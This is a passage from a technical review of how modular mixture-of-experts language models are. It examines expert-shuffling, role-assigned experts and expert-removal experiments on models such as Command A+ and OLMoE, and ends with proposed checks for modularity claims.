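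In the robustness test, the researchers shuffled the experts in each layer, so that tokens went to the wrong ones. When they shuffled every layer, perplexity rose by 237% in PathMoE, to about 41, and by 5,328% in the standard model, to about 700. (The paper prints "5.328%", but also states that PathMoE was 22.5 times more robust, which fits only the larger number.) Gu and colleagues suggest that PathMoE's experts hold more distributed representations. In other words, its experts are closer to being interchangeable than the standard model's. If the experts had sharply different functions, sending tokens to the wrong ones should badly hurt performance, so this robustness is evidence against distinct pathways, even though PathMoE's routes are more regular. The experts are still far from identical, since shuffling them more than tripled perplexity.

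### Roles chosen by people

In Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners, AlKhamissi and colleagues decide what each expert is for. The four experts in a layer start as identical copies of the whole layer, including its attention step. Their intended roles are language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, and a router sends each token to one copy per layer. Training has three stages:

- **Assigned experts.** The researchers collected 3,055 problems with step-by-step solutions, many of them written by OpenAI's o1 model. Another model, GPT-4o, assigned each phrase of a solution to one of the four roles, and only the matching expert processed and learned from it.
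- **Router.** They froze everything else and trained the routers on the same problems, this time without using the labels.
- **Whole model.** They trained all the weights on 939,000 general examples. No labels or added losses protected the roles.

The experts largely kept their roles through the last stage, even though it used about 300 times as many examples as the first. The routers sent arithmetic mainly to the logic expert and questions about people's feelings mainly to the social expert. Across 1,000 short sentences, the probability the routers gave the social expert also correlated at 0.7 with independent human ratings of how much each sentence concerned someone's mental state.

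Removing the logic expert sharply reduced accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder problems, while removing the social expert slightly improved it. On broader exams, some subjects depended on one expert and others on several. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that removing the language expert harmed every benchmark. In all five models they trained, the early layers sent most tokens to this expert whatever the subject, and the later layers sent them to the others. The labels assigned a phrase to the same role at every layer, so this difference between layers emerged by itself. EMO's early layers also distinguished little between subjects.

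The researchers then used tests that neuroscientists use to locate brain networks by comparing activity on contrasting materials, such as sentences and lists of made-up words. The test for demanding problems picked out the logic expert. The test for language favoured the language expert in early layers but the world expert in later ones. The test for reasoning about other minds worked poorly, perhaps because it has only 10 pairs of items.

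Models with roles fixed in advance matched or outperformed versions with four unlabelled copies trained on the same data. The gains were clear for a model based on Llama 1B, but smaller and less consistent for Llama 3B. However, when the researchers copied only the feed-forward networks and let the experts share attention, as most MoE models do, the experts did not clearly specialise at some model sizes. The researchers have not tried base models larger than 3 billion parameters.

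### Assumptions and pathway criteria

The methods differ in how much they assume about the right division of labour, and in which of the three criteria researchers have tested.

| Method | Assumption | Consistent between runs | Self-sufficient | Distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMO | A document has one main subject | Untested | Yes, for most exam subjects | Yes, by subject |
| ModuleFormer | Confident, even routing yields modules | Untested | Partly, after fine-tuning | Somewhat, by domain |
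| PathMoE | Nearby layers need similar routing | Untested | Untested | Partly, by type of word |
| Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners | People can name useful roles | Similar roles in five models, set by labels | Barely tested | Yes, by chosen role |

EMO's assumption is weak enough to apply to almost any training text, but it will fail for some documents, such as a forum page that moves from tax law to Python. Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners requires people to choose the roles and label examples, but expert 2 then has the same role in every model, so researchers do not have to match experts between runs. This agreement is little evidence of what training would produce by itself. Training EMO twice would show whether the same subjects share experts both times.

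Self-sufficiency can also conflict with reuse. A group of experts that works alone must contain its own version of any general skill, such as handling commas, unless the shared expert or the attention layers supply it. EMO's tokens cluster by subject rather than word type, so commas in a medical article and in a film review probably go to different experts, much as Csordás and colleagues' networks learned addition twice. This duplication could be one reason for the full model's slightly lower scores, though nobody has tested that. In Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners, by contrast, all the other experts rely on the language expert. The model therefore does not need four versions of basic language processing, but the logic expert cannot do mathematics well without the language expert.

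## Testing modularity by removing experts

AlKhamissi and colleagues knew which expert was supposed to handle logic because they had trained it for that role. In an ordinary model, researchers don't know in advance which experts belong together, so they usually guess from routing records, which list the experts that processed each token. Removing those experts and measuring the damage tests the guess more directly, though it can also mislead.

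### What routing records leave out

A routing record shows that an expert ran and how much weight it had, but the model may work just as well without it. The expert's output may be tiny, or another expert may produce the same output.

Song and Zheng (2026), in *RAZOR*, give a numerical example. Three experts have equal routing weights and return 8, 3 and 10, so the layer's output is their average, 7. Without the first expert the average is 6.5, without the second it is 9, and without the third it is 5.5. Removing the second expert changes the output four times as much as removing the first, despite their equal weights. Recording the size of each output as well would not fix this. If the third expert returned −10 instead of 10, the sizes would be the same, but removing the second expert would now change the output least.

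In general, let $c$ be the layer's output and $f_i$ the output of expert $i$, which has weight $w_i$. Removing the expert and rescaling the other weights to add up to 1 changes the layer's output by

$$\frac{w_i}{1-w_i}\,\lVert f_i - c \rVert .$$

The damage therefore depends on how far the expert's output is from the mixture, which no routing record contains.

The effect of removing an expert also depends on how it is removed. Setting its output to zero puts nothing in its place, while blocking it in the router causes the next-ranked expert to be used instead. If the replacement in the first example returns 9 and all weights stay equal, removing the third expert moves the average by 0.33 instead of 1.5.

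### Six families in Command A+

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested for modules in Command A+, an open-weight model from the company Cohere. It has 218 billion parameters, of which 25 billion are active for any token. Each token uses 8 of 128 experts per layer, plus a shared expert. The test had four steps:

1. The researchers ran labelled text through the model and recorded the routing. For each of six kinds of text, they chose the 16 experts with the highest "lift", a measure of how much more the router uses an expert for that text than it usually does. The six families were Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning. The researchers registered the families and their expected roles before removing anything, so they could not redefine a family to fit the results.
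2. They blocked one family at a time in every MoE layer by setting its router scores to minus infinity. The router then chose other experts.
3. They did the same with about ten random sets of 16 experts, because removing any eighth of the experts does some harm. A family's effect counted only if it was more than two standard deviations above the random average.
4. They required selectivity. The largest harm to any other kind of text could be at most a third of the harm to the family's own kind.

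They measured harm mainly as the rise in the model's loss per token, in nats. A rise of one nat means the model typically gives the correct token about 2.7 times less probability.

Removing the Arabic family raised the loss on Arabic Wikipedia articles by 1.80 nats, far above the limit of 0.64 from the random sets. Perplexity rose from 8.2 to 49. The largest increase in loss for another language was 0.43 nats, for English. The ratio is 0.43/1.80, or 0.24, so the Arabic family passes.

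Removing the code family raised the loss on code by 0.49 nats, well above the random limit of 0.08. But it also raised the loss on mathematics by 0.17 nats, 0.35 times the increase on code, so the family fails the test by 0.009 nats.

| Family | Harm to own text | Random limit | Largest other harm | Ratio | Registered rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.24 | pass | pass |
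| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.33 | pass | fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.59 | fail | fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 0.22 | pass | fail |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 0.35 | fail | fail |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | – | fail | fail |

The "largest other harm" includes only harm to other languages for a language family, and only harm to other skills for a skill family. The Arabic result therefore shows that the family is separate from other languages, but it doesn't show whether removing it harms mathematics.

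### From three families to one

Three families passed the registered rule, but Spanish passed by only 0.002 nats. Two families would have passed if the limit had been 0.30 instead of one third, and four would have passed if it had been 0.36.

Only Arabic passed the stricter rule, which accounts for uncertainty. Salomone and colleagues resampled the test items to get a 95% interval for each effect. The rule required the lower end of the interval for a family's own text to exceed the random limit, and the upper end for the worst-affected other text to be below a third of that lower end.

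A module can fail the stricter rule simply because the samples are small. Mathematics had the lowest ratio of any family. The interval for its own effect had a lower end of 0.33, so to pass, the interval for its effect on general reasoning needed an upper end below 0.11, only 0.03 above the estimate of 0.08. An interval that narrow was unlikely with samples of this size. The result for mathematics is therefore inconclusive, although Salomone and colleagues count it among the families whose apparent modularity disappears.

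They have a better argument that the mathematics family is far from selective. When they changed the metric to whether answers were right or wrong, removing the family cut accuracy by 16 percentage points on mathematics and 11 points on MMLU-Pro, their test of general reasoning. They suggest that the two skills share some reasoning, which the model uses when it has to work out an answer but not when it only has to assign a probability to a short given one. However, the samples were tiny. There were only 25 mathematics problems, so the 16-point drop amounts to four problems.

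The result for the code family also depended on the metric. Removing the family left accuracy on 60 programming problems unchanged but raised the loss on the text of the problems by 1.29 nats. It also raised the loss on mathematics text by 0.62 nats, so the family fails the modularity test on this measure as well.

The result for Spanish depended on the corpus. Spanish passed clearly on translated passages, but on Wikipedia articles, removing the Spanish experts harmed Arabic by 0.43 nats, almost exactly the limit. Salomone and colleagues attribute the harm to experts that the Spanish and Arabic families share, but they did not test this. The families share two experts, the average overlap between two random sets of 16 out of 128.

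Removing 16 random experts could raise the loss on Arabic by up to about 0.64 nats, so general damage is a simpler explanation for the rise of 0.43. The selectivity rule compares a family's effect with that of random removal on the family's own text, but not on other text. Subtracting the average random harm from the effects on both kinds of text would be fairer, and Spanish might then pass. Salomone and colleagues report only the upper limits of the random harm, not the averages, so readers can't make this correction.

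### Controls and limits

Most of the experiments used Command A+ with its expert weights compressed to four bits. With 16-bit weights, the Arabic effect was 1.81 nats and Arabic was again the only family to pass the stricter rule, so compression doesn't explain the main result. However, Spanish now missed the registered rule by 0.015.

To check that their method could find modules at all, the researchers also applied it to a positive control, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which Bandarkar and colleagues had found separate language and task experts. The sets of leading experts for two languages had a Jaccard similarity of 0.60, compared with 0.19 for a language and a task. In Command A+, the corresponding figures were 0.49 and 0.40. The control compares only routing, because the researchers report no removals in Qwen3, so it does not show that the removal test can detect a module.

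A model trained to have modules would be a better control. One candidate is EMO, which the research institute Ai2 trained to work with small subsets of its experts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes another, made by moving hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can delete. In one model, deleting these experts cut the score on a hazardous biology test from 80.8% to 32.4%, while MMLU fell from 80.1% to 77.2%. The ratio of the MMLU loss to the biology loss is 0.06, far below the Arabic family's 0.24.

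There was no negative control either. One could choose 16 experts in the same way for a meaningless category, such as articles with an even number of words, and check that they fail.

The families may be defined too crudely. Salomone and colleagues identify the experts that Spanish and Arabic share only as numbers 30 and 86, and block each family in every layer. This suggests that a family is one list of 16 numbers applied to all 32 layers. Since experts are numbered arbitrarily within each layer, choosing 16 separately for each layer might produce cleaner families.

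Salomone and colleagues studied one model, with 80 to 150 items per category for the loss measurements, and do not claim that one module in six is typical. They suggest that Arabic separates because its script and vocabulary are distinctive, but Chinese also has a distinctive script and its ratio was 0.59. They acknowledge that they cannot say why Arabic is special.

### Whether routing statistics predict importance

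For five of the six families, removal did more harm to the family's own text than removing random sets did, so routing records are somewhat useful for finding candidates. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) asked more specifically whether, among the experts active for a token, those with higher statistics matter more.

They tested OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite at five layers each, using four statistics. Two describe routing, namely how often the router selects an expert and the expert's average weight when active. The other two describe the size and variability of the expert's activations. This gives 60 combinations of model, layer and statistic.

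For each combination, they sampled 200 tokens of Wikipedia text. At each token they set the output of the highest-ranked active expert to zero and recorded the change in loss, $\Delta L_{\text{high}}$, then did the same with the lowest-ranked one. The effect size is the average difference divided by its standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}(\Delta L_{\text{high}} - \Delta L_{\text{low}})}{\text{sd}(\Delta L_{\text{high}} - \Delta L_{\text{low}})} .$$

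Every effect was below 0.23. If the differences followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.23 would mean that the higher-ranked expert mattered more for about 59% of tokens, compared with 50% by chance. No combination passed both of the study's significance tests after correction for the number of tests run. Engmann and colleagues conclude that none of the four statistics predicts an expert's importance for a token.

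Engmann and colleagues say the signs of the effects are inconsistent, as they would be with no true effect. This seems right for the routing statistics, whose effects were positive in 18 of 30 combinations, close to the 15 expected by chance. But the activation statistics had positive effects in 26 of 30, and activation size alone had them in 14 of 15, which looks more like a real but very weak effect of activation size. Its average effect is about 0.06, which corresponds to 53% of tokens and would be little help in choosing experts.

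To show that their test could detect an effect, Engmann and colleagues repeated it with each expert's routing weight on the token itself. In the last layer of OLMoE, this gave an effect of 0.231 (p = 0.0013). This control is less convincing than it looks, because they dismissed a similar effect of 0.222, for activation variability in the last layer of Qwen1.5-MoE, when the second significance test gave p = 0.036. For the OLMoE control, the second test gave p = 0.019, which also misses its corrected threshold of 0.01. If the two results are judged by the same standard, either one of the 60 combinations succeeded or the control failed.

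### Knocking out single experts

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) reports much clearer effects in a small model with about 80 million parameters. Each of its eight layers has 1,024 tiny experts, each of which reads one direction of the hidden state and writes one direction back. The router represents tokens and experts as directions in a shared space and picks the experts whose directions are closest to the token's.

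They gave the model the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" and disabled the expert with the most weight in one layer. The probability of "brain" as the next word fell from 15.6% to 3.9%. In another test, they blocked experts they had labelled by the words each one promotes. Blocking an expert for time words reduced the probability of those words by 33.7%, and blocking one for place names reduced the probability of place names by 23.2%. Blocking experts for numbers and for connecting words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely activated them for the test prompts.

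Blocking a random expert changed nothing, but this comparison is close to meaningless because a token uses about 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer, so a random expert has about a 1% chance of being active. The right comparison is with another expert that the router chose. Ternovtsii and Bilak also call the shifts selective, but in this test they did not report the effect on other categories of words. Blocking the expert for place names changed the model's whole set of predictions nearly four times as much as blocking the one for time words, even though its target words fell less, so it probably affects more than place names.

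In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) later used a better comparison in a much larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. On prompts where the router had chosen one expert associated with religion, they removed either that expert or another whose output was of similar size. Removing the religion expert lowered the probability of religious words by 0.09 percentage points more than removing the other expert did, but the interval for this difference ran from 0.43 points more to 0.24 points less, so the difference was not reliable.

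Yet the same kind of expert can influence the model's predictions. When Athmaram and colleagues forced tokens through religion experts in 16 middle layers, religious words became about seven times as likely as with randomly chosen experts. They had found these experts using Chinese words and measured the effect on English ones, so the experts were not just repeating their own inputs. The intervention gave the experts far more weight than usual, but a group of experts can evidently push a model towards a topic even if the model does not depend on any one of them.

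### How redundancy hides a module

Removing one expert at a time can make two interchangeable experts both look useless, as Béna and Goodman warned. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that such tests systematically miss redundant causes.

*Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) gives a formal example of how scoring experts one by one can miss redundancy. Three identical experts and two specialists each handle one of five inputs, so all five experts get the same score. A developer who can keep only three might keep the identical ones and lose both specialists, although one of the identical experts and the two specialists could handle all five inputs.

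Redundancy can also make a real module fail a selectivity rule. Suppose that removing a Spanish module would raise the loss on Spanish by 1.5 nats and on Arabic by 0.3, a ratio of 0.2. If other experts can do half of the module's work on Spanish, the Spanish loss rises by only 0.75 and the ratio becomes 0.4, so the same module no longer passes.

The active experts in a layer are highly redundant. Engmann and colleagues removed up to seven of the eight active experts in one layer of OLMoE at a time. With seven removed, loss rose by an average of at most 0.083 nats in five of the six layers they tested, and by 0.431 nats in the last layer. Even in the last layer, the median rise was below 0.02 nats, and most of the increase came from a small minority of tokens. But the other 15 layers were intact each time, so the result does not mean that a model can do without most of its experts in every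 layer at once.

Removing experts together can reveal effects that single removals miss, because the effects do not always add up. In Song and Zheng's example with outputs of 8, 3 and 10, removing the first or third expert changes the average by 0.5 or 1.5 respectively, but removing both changes it by 4. Nobody can test every combination, though, because there are about $10^{20}$ ways to choose 16 experts from 128. Larger removals also do more general damage, which makes selectivity harder to show.

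### How random sets can mislead

When random sets of experts are used as a baseline, the result depends on which experts they happen to include. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found that removing just three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B cut its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 90% to 42%. Removing three random experts had no noticeable effect. The three "super experts" produce extreme values that later attention steps rely on, whatever the text is about.

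A random set that takes 16 of the 128 experts in every layer of Qwen3 has about a 33% chance of including at least one of the three super experts. Removing such a set would do far more harm than removing the other random sets, which would make the test harder for a real module to pass. A candidate module that contains a super expert has the opposite problem, since removing it harms everything. Su and colleagues found super experts in every model they examined, but Salomone and colleagues do not say whether Command A+ has any.

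Random results can vary widely even without such outliers. *Efficient Expert Pruning for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2024) reports that Mixtral with four of its eight experts per layer removed at random averaged 63.8 on one test, with a standard deviation of 17.5, compared with 89.0 for the full model. An estimate of this spread from about ten draws, as in the Command A+ study, is typically off by around a quarter. Even if a family mattered no more than a random set, removing it would do more harm than removing any of ten random sets about one time in eleven.

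The router may also use one set of experts more than another of the same size. The Arabic family consists of experts that the router favours for Arabic, so removing it disrupts more of the processing of Arabic text than removing a random set does. The larger effect could therefore mean only that heavily used experts matter more than rarely used ones. Athmaram and colleagues controlled for this in their forcing experiment by also testing experts matched to the religion experts in how often they were active or in the size of their output. The religion experts still raised the probability of religious words 3.7 times as much as the experts matched for activity and 6.6 times as much as those matched for output size.

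The size of the random sets also matters. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) compares "circuits", small parts of a network that supposedly produce a particular behaviour, with random parts. With one method of removal, the circuits stood out less as the random parts grew, because a larger random part is more likely to contain the circuit, and removing it then does similar damage.

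Doing more damage than random removal is not enough to show that the removed parts are specialised. Zhou and colleagues removed the 10% of neurons that contributed most to one kind of text, regardless of which experts they belonged to. Removing the neurons for code reduced scores on two programming tests to almost zero in all six models, while removing a random 10% lowered scores by at most 16 points on any test. In Command A+, by contrast, removing an eighth of the experts left programming accuracy unchanged. This difference is consistent with a domain's processing being spread across many experts. But Zhou and colleagues tested each model only on tasks that matched the removed neurons. Their method also favours neurons with large outputs, so it may have removed parts of super experts and damaged the models generally.

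One of their results also shows why scores should be checked against the model's actual answers. Removing the medical neurons from Qwen1.5-MoE raised its accuracy on a medical test from 14.6% to as much as 46.4%. The original model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions, and the removal only changed which answers it gave most often.

### What a claim of modularity should pass

These problems suggest a set of checks for anyone who claims that a group of experts is a module:

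1. Choose the group, its function and the pass mark before removing anything, and test on text that played no part in the choice.
2. Compare the group with at least a hundred random groups that match it in layer, activity and output size. Check separately for super experts.
3. Measure the harm to unrelated functions of every kind, and subtract the average random harm from these figures as well as from the harm to the group's own function.
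4. Use at least two collections of text and two metrics, one of which requires the model to complete the task. Read some of its answers.
5. Calculate an interval for the selectivity ratio itself, and call the result inconclusive if the interval includes the pass mark.
6. Look for a double dissociation with a second group.
7. If removing the group does little, remove likely substitutes along with it. If whole experts show no selective effect, try removing directions of activity, as Saha and colleagues did.
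8. Run the same removals on a model with a known module and on a group that should not be one.
9. To claim a pathway, also test whether the group works alone and recurs between training runs, as Cook and colleagues tried to do with their Mixture-of-Pathways model.
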